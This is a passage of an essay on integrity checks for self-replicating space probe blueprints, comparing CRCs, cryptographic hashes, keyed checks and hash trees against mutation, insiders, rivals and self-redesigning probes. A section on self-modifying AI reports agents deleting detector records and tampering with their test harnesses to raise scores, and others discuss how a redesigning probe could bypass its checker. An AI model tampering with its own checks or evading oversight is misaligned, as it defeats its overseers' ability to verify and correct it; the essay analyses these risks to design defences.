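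The method is the same for a CRC-32 over the whole gigabyte. The agent makes any change, computes its effect on the check value and then sets 32 other bits to cancel it. Any 32 neighbouring bits will do, so four bytes of unused filler are enough, and the agent finds their values by solving 32 linear equations. A blueprint without filler is hardly safer, because it probably contains pairs of steps that a machine can carry out in either order. Swapping the steps in a pair has a known effect on the check value. Once the agent has 32 swaps with independent effects, some combination of them will restore the old value.

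A longer CRC makes the forger's calculation longer but doesn't prevent forgery. A 256-bit CRC misses about one random block of data in 10⁷⁷, but an agent with 256 spare bits to set can make the CRC match every time. Starting the division from a fixed nonzero value doesn't help either, because it affects the original and the forgery equally and cancels out.

### The first Wi-Fi encryption standard

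WEP, the original encryption standard for Wi-Fi, relied on CRC-32 to catch tampering. The sender computed the CRC of a message, then encrypted the message and the CRC together by XORing them with a stream of secret bits. The receiver decrypted both and accepted the message if the CRC matched. An attacker could see neither the message nor its CRC.

In *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (2001), Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner described several serious flaws in WEP, which they blamed on the misuse of cryptographic components. One of the flaws came from the linearity of the CRC. Suppose the data 1101, with its check value 001, is encrypted with the secret bits 0110101 to give 1011100. An attacker who knows neither the message nor the secret bits can still flip the first data bit. The table shows that the check value must then change by 101, so the attacker flips the encrypted bits marked by 1000101.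 The receiver gets 0011001, decrypts it to 0101100, and accepts the message because 100 is the correct check value for the data 0101.

This also limits the Foresight Institute's idea of encrypting a replicator's instructions so that one flipped bit scrambles all of them. With a cipher like WEP's, flipping one encrypted bit flips exactly one decrypted bit, so the designers would need a cipher that spreads each change throughout the decrypted instructions.

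### Keeping the digest out of reach

A cryptographic hash prevents this kind of algebra because nobody knows how to work out which other bits to change to keep the digest the same. But the hash function is public, so anyone can compute a new digest. If the digest is stored in the same memory as the blueprint, an agent who can rewrite one can rewrite the other. The agent can alter the blueprint, hash the new version in a few seconds, and replace the old digest, after which every later check passes. Against this agent, SHA-256 is no better than the sum of 51, and a longer hash would not help.

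The agent could also leave the digest alone and replace the comparison program with one that accepts everything. A hash therefore helps only if the agent can change neither the reference digest nor the machine that compares digests. The hash reduces what needs protecting from a gigabyte to 32 bytes and a comparing circuit.

A hash exposes a deliberate change only if the agent cannot also alter the digest or the program that compares it. Somebody who alters a blueprint in transmission has no access to a digest already aboard the receiving probe, so the hash will expose the change. But an agent who controls a parent probe can alter its blueprint, digest and comparing program together. The offspring will inherit all three, and their own checks will pass however good the hash is. Only a machine outside the agent's control, such as another probe with its own copy of the founding digest, could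 detect that the blueprints differ.

### Second preimages and collisions

If the reference digest and the comparing machine are safe, the agent has to find a different blueprint with the same digest. How hard this is depends on whether the digest is already fixed.

Once the designers have fixed the founding digest, an agent who wants to alter the blueprint needs a second preimage, a different input with the same digest as the original. A hash is second-preimage resistant if finding one is infeasible. If the agent has no better method than trial and error, the agent makes the desired change, then varies some filler and hashes each variant until one matches. With SHA-256, each trial succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the search takes about 2²⁵⁶ trials.

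A designer who can prepare two versions of a blueprint before anyone records the digest has an easier task, because any two inputs with the same digest will do. Such a pair is called a collision, and a hash is collision resistant if finding one is infeasible. With an 8-bit digest, matching a given value takes 256 trials on average, but 20 random inputs form 190 pairs, so it is more likely than not that two of them share a digest.

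The designer writes a harmless blueprint and a harmful one and finds 128 places in each where either of two forms would work equally well. The designer then computes the digests of all the resulting variants, about 2¹²⁸ for each version. These variants form 2²⁵⁶ pairs of one harmless and one harmful blueprint, and about one pair should have the same digest. The designer submits the harmless blueprint from that pair, the reviewers approve it and record its digest, and the designer loads the harmful one into the first probe. No probe in any generation can tell the two apart by checking against the founding digest.

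Reviewers can defend against a prepared collision with little effort. After receiving the final blueprint, they can add 32 random bytes at the front and record the digest of the result. The designer's two prepared versions will almost certainly no longer have matching digests, so the designer would need a second preimage. The bytes have to go at the front because two versions that already bring SHA-256 to the same state will still have the same digest if the reviewers append the same bytes to both.

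The figure of 2²⁵⁶ trials for a second preimage is slightly too high for SHA-256 when the input is as long as a blueprint. While hashing the gigabyte, the function passes through more than 15 million intermediate states. If an altered blueprint reaches any of them, the agent can continue with the original blocks from that point and end with the original digest. SHA-256 includes the total length in its padding, but a known technique lets the agent adjust the filler between the change and the match so that the total length stays the same. With about 2²⁴ states to aim for, the search takes about 2²³² trials. However, the filler overwrites that part of the original, so reducing the search this far would mean losing most of the blueprint. An agent that can lose only one megabyte has about 16,000 states to aim for and needs about 2²⁴² trials.

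### The forged Windows update

Flame, an espionage program researchers found on computers in the Middle East in May 2012, used a collision much as a dishonest designer would. It spread by posing as a Microsoft security update with a forged digital signature. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can verify with the matching public key. Signers normally sign a file's digest rather than the file itself, so a genuine signature on one file is also valid for any other file with the same digest.

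The digest in this case came from MD5, an older hash with a 128-bit output. Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, trace the forgery to a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker picks two different beginnings and computes endings that give both the same digest. The attackers didn't need a second preimage, because they could influence what was signed. Forging the signature on an update that already existed would have been much harder. Preimage attacks on full MD5, which find an input that produces a given digest, are still theoretical, although Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks*, made them somewhat more efficient.

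According to CWI, the Dutch research institute where Stevens worked, Flame used a completely new variant of the chosen-prefix attack on MD5, though Stevens had at first assumed it was a copy of the attack he published in 2009. CWI said that the variant's design "required world-class cryptanalysis". A capable agent may therefore be able to do more than published attacks show.

### What a star's power can buy

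A civilization that could interfere with probes across a galaxy might also command the full output of a star, so the trial counts need comparing with a physical limit. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T requires at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This is Landauer's limit. At 3 kelvin, just above the temperature of empty space, it comes to

1.38×10⁻²³ × 3 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9×10⁻²³ joules per bit

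The calculation assumes 10⁵ erasures per trial. A count in *Free State Words, Claws and Lists* (Porechna, Benisek and colleagues, 2026) supports this figure. The program in that paper uses about 206 operations, each on 256 bits, to process one block through 39 of SHA-256's 64 rounds. This comes to about 53,000 bit operations, or 86,000 for all 64 rounds. One block per trial is realistic even for a gigabyte blueprint, because the agent can vary the filler within a single block and check whether the state after that block matches the original.

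A trial then costs 2.9×10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the Sun's output of 3.8×10²⁶ watts pays for 1.3×10⁴⁴ trials a second.

| Search | Trials | Time at the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, 256-bit digest | 2¹²⁸ | 2.6 microseconds |
| Second preimage, SHA-256, nearly all the blueprint expendable | 2²³² | 1.7×10¹⁸ years |
| Second preimage, 256-bit digest | 2²⁵⁶ | 2.8×10²⁵ years |
| Collision, 512-bit digest | 2²⁵⁶ | 2.8×10²⁵ years |
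| Second preimage, 512-bit digest | 2⁵¹² | 3×10¹⁰² years |

The figure in microseconds measures the energy a collision search needs, not how long the search would take. To radiate the Sun's output as heat at 3 kelvin, the computer would need a surface more than a quarter of a light year in radius, and signals would take months to cross it. At 300 kelvin the radius could be about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, but each trial would use a hundred times as much energy. Even then, finding a collision would take only as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth in about a week. Memory isn't an obstacle either, since known search methods store only a small sample of the digests they compute. Designers who fear a powerful insider should assume that a 256-bit digest doesn't resist collisions.

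Second preimages look safe by comparison if finding one takes the 2²⁵⁶ search. Even with 10¹¹ stars like the Sun, that search would take 2.8×10¹⁴ years, far longer than the roughly 10¹⁰ years that such a star lasts. The 2²³² search would take only about 17 million years, which is within the time that probes might need to fill the galaxy.

### Reversible computers and quantum search

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing bits. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, can avoid nearly all erasures and in principle has no minimum energy per trial. The number of trials it can make then depends on how much matter it uses and how fast it runs. If an agent turned the mass of the Sun into reversible hashing engines of a million carbon atoms each, it would have about 10⁵⁰ engines. At a billion trials a second each, they would finish 2²⁵⁶ trials in 37 billion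 years. Nobody knows how to build such a machine or stop it from collapsing under its own weight, but this time is about 10¹⁵ times shorter than the one in the table, so the energy argument alone doesn't prove that a 256-bit digest is secure.

A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm can search N possibilities in roughly √N steps, so finding a second preimage for a 256-bit digest would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. *Quantum Resource Analysis of Low-Round Keccak/SHA-3 Preimage Attack* (2025) applies the same square-root speedup to an attack on three rounds of SHA-3, cutting about 2⁵⁸ steps to 2²⁹, and notes that the real gain depends on the cost of running the hash as a quantum circuit. In *Compressed Permutation Oracles Revisited* (2026), Carolan and Majenz proved that no quantum algorithm that treats the core of the hash as a random black box can do much better. For the part of SHA-2 that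 processes each block, they bounded the chance of success after T steps at roughly T²/2ⁿ for a preimage and T³/2ⁿ for a collision, where n is the length of the digest. They proved similar bounds for SHA-3.

The steps of Grover's algorithm must run in sequence, so dividing the search among M machines makes it only √M times as fast. If each machine performs a billion steps a second, finding a second preimage for a 256-bit digest within a billion years takes about 7×10²⁵ machines. At 10⁵ erasures a step and 3 kelvin, they would draw about 2×10¹⁷ watts, a little more than the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Error correction would multiply the power needed many times, but a star supplies nearly two billion times as much as the machines would draw without it. The same search against a 512-bit digest would need about 8×10¹⁰² machines, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

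That is a strong case for a 512-bit digest, which takes 32 more bytes. Protection against collisions improves less. A quantum computer needs at least about 2¹⁷¹ steps to find a collision in a 512-bit digest, and the known method that reaches this bound must store about as many digests, which amounts to roughly one bit for every thousand atoms in the Sun. The reviewers' random bytes protect against collisions better than a digest of any length.

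### How far the published attacks reach

All these counts assume that trial and error is the best available method. Nobody has proved this for any hash in common use. Cryptographers instead attack versions with fewer rounds and track how close the successful attacks come to the full number of rounds.

The best collision attack on SHA-256 stayed at 31 of the 64 rounds for more than a decade. In February 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues reached 37 rounds in *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*. By June, Li, Liu and colleagues had reached 38 rounds, with a complexity of about 2¹⁰⁴, in *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*. They had also made the 36-round attack feasible to run, but judged their method useless at 39 rounds, where its complexity would be 2¹⁶⁸. In November, Porechna and colleagues reduced the complexity of a 39-round attack to about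 2⁹⁹.

That attack combines submissions that participants in a public contest wrote with AI coding agents. Li and colleagues had unnecessarily fixed two words of the internal state. The attack leaves them free, so a search of about 2¹¹ steps can satisfy a condition that previously took 2³² random trials. Freeing two more words reduces the work needed to satisfy the next condition as well. Porechna and colleagues have tested the parts of the attack but have not run it in full, and it relies on a measured probability for the later rounds.

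| Function | Rounds attacked, of total | Cost of a collision | Cost by trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 39 of 64 | about 2⁹⁹ | 2¹²⁸ |
| SHA-512 | 39 of 80 | about 2¹⁰¹ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| SHA3-256 | 5 of 24 | practical | 2¹²⁸ |
| SHA3-384 | 5 of 24 | about 2¹⁶⁴ | 2¹⁹² |
| SHA3-512 | 4 of 24 | about 2²²⁵ | 2²⁵⁶ |

The SHA-3 figures come from *Refining Probabilistic-Linearization TIDA for 5-Round SHA3-384 Collision Attacks* (Yan, Bao and Li, 2026). SHA-3 clearly has the larger margin, and its designers are confident enough to support a faster version with 12 rounds (Keccak Team, *News archives 2025*, 2025).

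Someone altering a finished blueprint needs a preimage attack instead, and these attacks cover more rounds of SHA-2. Guo and colleagues attack 47 rounds of SHA-256 and 51 of SHA-512, in what they call the first improvement on theoretical attacks on SHA-2 in a decade. *Practical Preimage Attacks on 3-Round Keccak-256* (Lin, He and Yu, 2025) presents a practical attack on three rounds of a 256-bit version of SHA-3.

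None of this threatens a full hash today. But a probe's digest might have to last for millions of years, and eight rounds in a single year is a poor basis for predicting that far ahead. SHA3-512 looks like the safer choice for a founding digest.

### The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed that their researchers had found the weaknesses, and said these did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers (The Hacker News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing*, 2026).

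Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms, and Soghoian (2026) criticizes this silence in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Indirect evidence suggests that hashes are not among them. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where*, reports that Chrome will stop trusting certain keys for ECDSA, a digital signature method, in March 2027. The post-quantum standards also depend on hashes. The signature scheme SLH-DSA, for example, consists almost entirely of calls to SHA-2 or SHA-3, so it would almost certainly be affected if either were badly broken. Anthropic's separate results of 30 November concern lattice problems, which underlie other post-quantum methods but not hashes.

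The November result about a hash is narrower. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, had AI agents search for collisions in Keccak, the design behind SHA-3. Using about 2⁴⁹ evaluations, the agents found one for a six-round contest version with a 160-bit digest, a challenge that had been open for 15 years. Standard SHA-3 has 24 rounds and a larger internal state, so the attack doesn't apply to it.

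In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (July 2026), the cryptographer JP Aumasson argued that language models would not break symmetric cryptography, the branch that includes hashes. Aumasson noted that Anthropic's model had improved an attack on seven of the ten rounds of the cipher AES but had found nothing against full AES. The full hashes have also remained unbroken since then. But the autumn's results show that AI agents have contributed to the best attacks on reduced versions, and a probe's adversary need not be limited to the models of 2026.

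A programme that accepts signed updates is at more risk than one that never changes its blueprint, because it depends on the signature method as well as the hash, and the known disruption has affected signatures.

### Checks with a secret key

A keyed check, whose value nobody can compute without a secret key, can have a proof of security that holds against any amount of computing power, which no public hash has. Mark Wegman and Larry Carter introduced the method in *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality* (1981). In their method, the sender picks a function at random from a large family, applies it to the message and hides the result by adding a random number used only once.

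A simple check of this type treats the numbers in the toy blueprint, 12, 7, 30 and 2, as the coefficients of a polynomial. The key consists of two secret numbers r and s between 0 and 96, and the check value is

12r⁴ + 7r³ + 30r² + 2r + s, modulo 97

With r = 5 and s = 40, the result is 57. The tamperer who changes the 2 to 10 and the 30 to 22 changes the total by 8r − 8r², which is zero modulo 97 only if r is 0 or 1. The old check value therefore fits the forgery for only two of the 97 possible values of r. Seeing the 57 doesn't help the tamperer guess r, because for each value of r, exactly one value of s gives 57.

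More generally, the difference between two four-number blueprints is a polynomial of degree at most four, which takes any given value for at most four values of r, so a forgery succeeds with a probability of at most 4/97, even if the forger also replaces the check value. For the gigabyte, split into 62.5 million blocks of 128 bits and checked with a prime slightly above 2¹²⁸, the limit is about 2×10⁻³¹ per attempt. A faster computer doesn't help the forger, because there is nothing to compute. *MMH* points out that because practical systems send many messages, they usually replace the one-time random numbers with pseudorandom ones, and the guarantee then depends on computing power again. A blueprint that never changes is a single message, so a probe programme would need only one truly random s.

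The same idea can make a CRC detect deliberate changes. In *LFSR-based Hashing and Authentication* (1994), Krawczyk keeps the division but picks a secret generator at random from the irreducible polynomials, which have no factors of lower degree. The two of degree 3 are 1011 and 1101. If an agent flips the data bits marked by 1011, the change passes if the secret generator is 1011 and fails if it is 1101. With longer data, the agent could flip seven bits in a row and pass under either generator, because 1111111 is the product of the two.

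That product is why the protection weakens with length, though slowly. There are about 2.9×10¹⁷ irreducible polynomials of degree 64, and no change to a gigabyte can be a multiple of more than about 125 million of them. A forgery therefore passes with a probability of at most about 4×10⁻¹⁰, and at degree 128 the limit falls to about 2×10⁻²⁹. The remainder also has to be hidden under one-time random bits, or an agent could factor the data together with its plain remainder and look for the generator among the factors. The arithmetic is no more complicated than that of an ordinary CRC, which anyone can forge because its generator is public and its remainder isn't hidden.

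A key is also hard to keep secret in a probe. Every machine that checks a blueprint needs the key, so an agent who opens one of 10¹¹ probes can forge blueprints for all of them, and a probe redesigning itself already has the key on board. Keeping the key at home doesn't solve the problem, because if the home world sent a probe a fresh value of r and asked for the matching result, an altered probe could answer from a stored copy of the original gigabyte while it built from another. Keyed checks suit messages between two places that the agent doesn't control, such as radio updates. For the blueprint aboard the probe, a public founding digest that nobody can rewrite is more useful than a key that 10¹¹ machines have to keep secret.

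## Which threat a probe civilization faces

A founding digest is useful only if the main danger is an unauthorized change to the blueprint. Writers on probes and on advanced AI disagree about whether that is the main danger, partly because they have different machines in mind.

### Mutation, intelligent action or learning

Tipler, Wiley, and Ellery and Eiben all treat mutation as the danger and engineering as the remedy. Ellery and Eiben trust engineering less than the others do. Although they propose several layers of safeguards, they warn that partial control is more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of control.

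Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that digital error correction makes random drift negligible. An institution run by AI systems could store its goals in many distant places, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could disrupt it. They extend this to computation by having several machines carry out each step and passing the most common result to the next. The amount of hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so going from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁴ operations takes about a third more hardware.

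The earlier calculations support them as far as copying is concerned, apart from faulty checkers and faults that all the copies share.

Finnveden and colleagues concede that error correction guarantees only that a machine stores its data and runs its programs correctly. A probe that learns can change its goals even when every circuit works as designed. For example, a probe told to avoid inhabited planets might revise its idea of what counts as life.

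Some writers on AI risk argue that error-correcting codes cannot secure any system that learns and rewrites itself. A bit is wrong if it differs from the original, but a wrong belief is much harder to define because the system is supposed to acquire new beliefs. CRCs catch damaged packets and virus scanners catch hostile programs, but neither can detect a fault in what a neural network has learned. Monitoring the network takes more machinery, which also needs monitoring, and the consequences of a fault can spread before an inspection finishes. Checks also remove only the faults they can detect, so undetectable ones accumulate.

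This argument is convincing about the limits of codes, but it is much weaker support for its supporters' claim that nobody could control such a system at all, because the effects that escape monitoring need not add up to a disaster. A probe programme could also stop learned faults from accumulating by starting every offspring from the original blueprint, without its parent's memories, as long as the parent followed this rule.

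Finnveden and colleagues suggest similar resets. For an important decision, an institution could restart a copy of its original AI, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask for its judgement. Less experienced systems could also supervise those that have learned more. Finnveden and colleagues would prefer to settle hard questions centrally, but a probe 50,000 light years from home would wait 100,000 years for an answer, so it would have to carry the original mind with it. The founding digest would then be useful even in a probe that learns, because the probe could use it to check that the stored mind was still the original.

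### Wiley's three scenarios

Wiley traces much of the old dispute to different ideas of what the probe is like, and describes three ways a runaway line might start. Malevolent makers might release one deliberately. Reckless makers, only slightly more advanced than we are, might add self-replication to a probe much like ours. Or a civilization at least 1,000 years ahead of us might build a highly intelligent probe for peaceful exploration, and the probe's descendants might go wrong. In Wiley's view, Sagan and Newman were thinking of the reckless makers and Tipler of the intelligent probe.

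Random corruption is the main threat to a simple probe. Checking for it takes only a 32-byte digest and a few seconds of computing, which even reckless makers could manage. The danger is that they would leave out the check or let each probe recompute the reference value from its own copy.

Wiley's dates suggest that reckless makers deserve more attention than Wiley gives them. Wiley expects replicating probes to become feasible 200 to 500 years after a civilization's technological rise, and places humanity about 100 years past its own. Humanity could therefore build them within 400 years, at least 600 years before it reached the level of Wiley's advanced civilization.

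Wiley argues that if we cannot imagine brilliant and wise humans turning into a cancer as they explored the galaxy, we shouldn't expect it of probes that are at least as intelligent. This is reasonable for a mutation that produces mindless replication, since an intelligent parent probe might well notice it. It is less reassuring about changes of purpose, since human colonists have often broken with the governments that sent them without any mutation.

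Wiley also suggests that exploration and colonization might merge, with a computerized population travelling in the exploring ships. In that case, the probes would be the civilization's own people, and a blueprint they could not change would govern them permanently.

Wiley sets aside the case of malevolent makers, but an integrity check preserves whatever design a probe's makers chose. A good hash would protect a harmful blueprint from mutations that might have disabled it, leaving other civilizations worse off.

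### Who controls the blueprint and the check

Whether a check adds protection depends on who can write the blueprint, who holds the reference digest and who runs the comparison. The table applies these questions to four cases, with the rival's case split into forging an update and capturing a probe.

| Case | Who can write the blueprint | Who holds the digest | Who runs the comparison | Check that adds protection |
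|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-program factory | Nobody after launch; only faults change it | Every probe | Parent and offspring | CRC or long digest |
| Probe that redesigns itself | The probe | The probe, and perhaps others | The probe, unless others inspect it | Digest held by others |
| Rival who forges an update | The rival, but only in transmission | The receiving probe | The receiving probe | Founding digest, or a signature if the probe accepts updates |
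| Rival who captures a probe | The rival | The rival, and other probes | The rival, unless others inspect the offspring | Digest held by other probes |
| Insider before launch | The insider | Reviewers, once they approve the blueprint | Reviewers before launch, probes afterwards | Reviewers' digest, if the change comes after approval |

A fixed-program factory always follows the same instructions, so it needs a check wide enough to catch random errors, but not a cryptographic one. Ellery and Eiben's lunar machines come close to this. They fix the neural weights in analogue circuits to prevent learning, but manufactured circuits vary slightly and may need their weights adjusted after construction, which Ellery and Eiben call a quandary. The blueprint's digest doesn't cover these adjustments because they aren't in the blueprint, so the designers would have to limit their size in some other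 way.

A rival might be another civilization. Wiley assumes that between 10⁵ and 10¹⁰ societies, including colonies, have arisen in the galaxy and that at least a tenth of them launch replicating probes. Even the low figure gives 10,000 launching societies, so if one in 10,000 were hostile, there would be one hostile programme. Wiley calculates that the solar system should contain at least 100 probes and presents their absence as a puzzle, but it is also a reason to think the assumptions are too high. A programme could also produce its own rivals, because a line of probes that had redesigned itself might later treat the unaltered ones as raw material.

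If a rival captures a probe and alters its blueprint, other probes might recognize the probe's offspring as altered, but the rival could still build unrelated replicators that don't use the blueprint.

The defence against an insider depends on when the insider acts. If the insider sabotages the blueprint before the reviewers approve it, the founding digest will authenticate the sabotaged version for as long as the programme lasts. If the insider swaps the blueprint after approval, the reviewers can detect the swap by reading the probe's memory just before launch and comparing its digest with their own record. They could also have separate teams compile the blueprint from the same plans, using different tools, and compare the digests. A mismatch would show that something had altered one team's result, but the comparison would not reveal sabotage in the shared plans, because it would affect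 every team's result.

An accidental escape starts in one copy, whereas an insider's change is in the first probe and all its descendants. If an insider had one chance in 10,000 of getting a harmful change approved, the risk would be 100,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁹. For a civilization with a good check against random corruption, insiders are probably a larger threat than mutation.

### A probe that redesigns itself

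A probe that redesigns itself can bypass the founding digest without finding a second preimage, by building offspring whose checkers use the new blueprint's digest or offspring with no checker.

Designers might try to prevent this by putting the comparison in locked hardware that stops the construction tools from using any blueprint whose digest differs from the founding one. But a replicator can, by definition, copy all its parts, including its tools. A probe able to redesign itself could build a second set of tools without the lock, unless the original tools also restricted every part they made.

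The founding digest is then useful only to other probes, which could inspect the redesigned one, find that its blueprint doesn't match, and refuse to share data or fuel. The inspector would have to read the blueprint the redesigned probe actually uses, not a stored copy of the original, and control something that probe needs. Refusal would have little effect on a probe that can get what it needs from any asteroid.

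Ellery and Eiben describe a stronger arrangement in EvoSphere, a proposed system for evolving robots. The robots' designs can recombine freely, but only one central facility builds the bodies, and its human operators can shut it down. A facility like this could check a blueprint and then build from the same copy, so the check wouldn't depend on a robot presenting the right one. Ellery and Eiben consider full centralization impractical for their own replicators because it gives up much of the benefit of self-replication. Interstellar probes would need a facility in every new star system, and the first probe to arrive would have to build it.

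A probe might still choose to keep the founding digest. If it wants its descendants to share its goals, the digest will protect them against noise and forged updates, but it will not prevent the descendants from abandoning those goals if they later decide on a new design.

### Evidence from self-modifying AI

Some present-day AI agents rewrite parts of their own software, and two studies offer limited evidence about what happens to the checks on them. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system in which coding agents modify their own code and a separate procedure scores each new version. One experiment aimed to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they had never run. One version quickly achieved a perfect score without solving the problem, by removing records that the detector relied on and that it had been told to leave alone. Another version in the same run scored 1.67 out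 of 2 without removing the records.

The agents took such shortcuts more often when they could see the checking code. Researchers can hide that code in a laboratory, but a probe that can read and understand its own blueprint can also read the design of its checker.

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for similar changes in the published records of five AI systems. They examined edits to the software around the language model, including the parts that run tests and record results. In every system, they found edits that undermined these functions, in 18.3% to 84.6% of iterations. The rate for the Darwin Gödel Machine was 63.1%, and its best final agents had inherited an average of 3.5 such edits. Some edits from the first ten iterations remained at the end of runs lasting 80 to 100 iterations.

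These rates are uncertain because a language model did the flagging. In a test with planted examples, it found 74.9% of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If an iteration contained ten harmless edits, each with that chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 48%. But the harmless examples closely resembled the bad ones, so ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms. The categories describe what an edit does, regardless of intent.

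The results show that a self-modifying system can weaken a check simply because doing so raises its score, and that later versions can inherit the change. Neither study shows that an intelligent probe would want to escape its check. The agents were trying to improve test scores, and *Darwin Godel Machine* reports no evidence of malicious behaviour.

One remedy is to run the check where the agent cannot change it. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that can edit much of its own software but not a protected kernel, which rejects any edit that changes even one byte of the kernel's files. Agents also run in separate environments without access to the kernel's code. A laboratory can enforce this separation because it controls the computers. A probe alone in another solar system builds its offspring's computers itself, so nobody else can enforce the separation there.

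### Parasites that nobody designed

A replicator can also acquire parasites without an intelligent attacker. Markose (2025), in *Gödelian embodied self-referential genomic intelligence*, points to transposable elements, stretches of DNA that copy or move themselves within a genome. They make up about 45% of the human genome. Markose argues that organisms evolved defences against this kind of hostile code, and compares these defences to the hashes that make digital records difficult to alter.

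The main example is the vertebrate immune system. The thymus, where immune cells mature, holds a record of about 85% of the genes the body uses. In Markose's account, immune cells compare this record with what they find elsewhere in the body, which lets them detect changes caused by viruses. Markose stresses that this system conserves the genome rather than improving it, and contrasts the system with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

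The comparison with a founding digest is loose because Markose's "hash" is a mathematical label for a gene's signal that it is under attack, and no cell computes a digest of its entire genome. Markose also presents part of the theory as conjecture. The abundance of transposable elements is better evidence that self-copying code can multiply in a genome despite the defences against it. The immune system also depends on many cells inspecting one another, and a lone probe has no neighbours to do this.

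If a copying fault duplicated a section of a probe's blueprint, a check against the founding digest would detect it like any other change. A scanner that looks for known parasites would be less reliable, because any variant that no longer matched its list would survive and multiply. Selection could therefore gradually produce parasites that the scanner missed.

Parasites could still spread in data that the digest doesn't cover. Suppose probes exchange by radio what they have learned, and a garbled message happens to make each receiver send it on. If each probe passes it to more than one other on average, the message will spread, although nobody wrote it and every blueprint remains intact. A programme can avoid this by letting probes act only on a fixed set of message types, or by clearing learned data before a probe builds offspring.

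### Authorized updates

Tipler intended a probe's makers to update its blueprint. Taylor and Dorin's *More Recent Developments* quotes his 1980 claim that a replicating probe could not become obsolete because its makers could instruct it by radio "to make the latest devices". A rival could use the same radio link to send its own instructions. Ellery and Eiben's receive-only radios wouldn't prevent this, because a probe can receive a forged update without transmitting anything.

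A founding digest would block the forgery but also the real update. If the designers found a fault in the navigation software and sent a small correction, the corrected blueprint would fail the comparison just as a sabotaged one would. The digests of both blueprints would look random, so the probe could not tell from them how much had changed or whether the change was an improvement.

The designers could rule out updates, which would make every mistake in the original permanent, or they could let the probes accept new blueprints with a valid digital signature from home. A signature shows that somebody used the right key, but not that the update is wise or that the original makers still control the key. An update sent 50,000 light years would arrive at least 50,000 years after its senders approved it, and they might belong to a civilization very different from the one that launched the probe.

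Theft of the key would also affect every probe that listens for updates. A one-in-a-million chance that somebody steals it and sends a harmful update during the programme would be 1,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁹. With the checks already described, accidental errors are a much smaller risk.

A compromise is to divide the blueprint so that the founding digest covers the checker, the construction system and the limit on offspring, while signed updates can change only navigation and scientific instruments. This would reduce the harm from a stolen key, but only if the changeable software could not send commands to the construction system. That would be harder to ensure if the changeable software were more intelligent.

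Updates to the checker need particular care, because a faulty checker could approve every later change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests running the old and new versions of an evaluator on the same fixed candidates and comparing both with a protected reference. A probe could test a new checker on stored examples of sound, damaged and sabotaged blueprints before adopting it. The test would expose a checker that had become too lenient in general, but could miss one written to accept a single harmful blueprint that wasn't among the examples.

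## Combining the checks and reading a failed one

A civilization that fears both radiation and tampering can have its probes run several checks in turn. The pattern of passes and failures gives some evidence of what went wrong.

### The layers in order

Suppose the designers divide the gigabyte into 244,380 blocks of 4,092 bytes and follow each with a four-byte CRC that uses the generator 0x90022004. Each block and its CRC together fill 4,096 bytes of memory, and the block is just short enough for the CRC to catch any five flipped bits.

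When a probe receives a copy, it first applies an error-correcting code, which repairs most scattered damage. It then computes the CRC of every block, which exposes damage that the code couldn't repair or repaired wrongly. Finally, it hashes the blocks, combines their digests in a hash tree and compares the value at the top with the founding digest.

Only the error-correcting code can restore lost data. The CRC is the one layer with a proven guarantee against small errors, and the hash tree catches forged CRCs and nearly all of the scrambled blocks that pass a CRC by chance. The CRC adds very little detection to a 256-bit hash and is mainly useful here as evidence about the cause of a failure.

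Every layer also adds something that can fail. Koopman and colleagues point out that error detection makes sound data less available, because a machine rejects that data when the check value is damaged or the checker is faulty.

### How a hash tree finds a bad block

For the toy blueprint 12, 7, 30, 2, the designers hash each number separately. They hash the first two digests together and the last two together, then hash those two results together to get the root. The root becomes the founding digest, replacing the one made by hashing the whole blueprint as one long input. The designers store the other digests alongside the blueprint.

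If the 2 turns into a 3, the root computed from the copy no longer matches the founding digest. To find the damage, the probe first hashes the two stored digests just below the root. If the result equals the founding digest, those two are genuine. The probe compares them with the values computed from the copy and finds that only the right half differs. One level down, the digest of the 30 matches but that of the last number doesn't, so the last number is wrong.

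Only the root digest has to be kept where an attacker can't change it, because a change to any other stored digest makes the comparison one level up fail.

Practical trees have more branches per node. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* describes one that packs 128 SHA-256 digests into each 4,096-byte hash block. The gigabyte blueprint needs 1,910 hash blocks at the lowest level, 15 at the next and one at the top. Together they take up about 7.9 megabytes, or 0.8% of the blueprint's size. The 512-bit digests recommended earlier would double that space.

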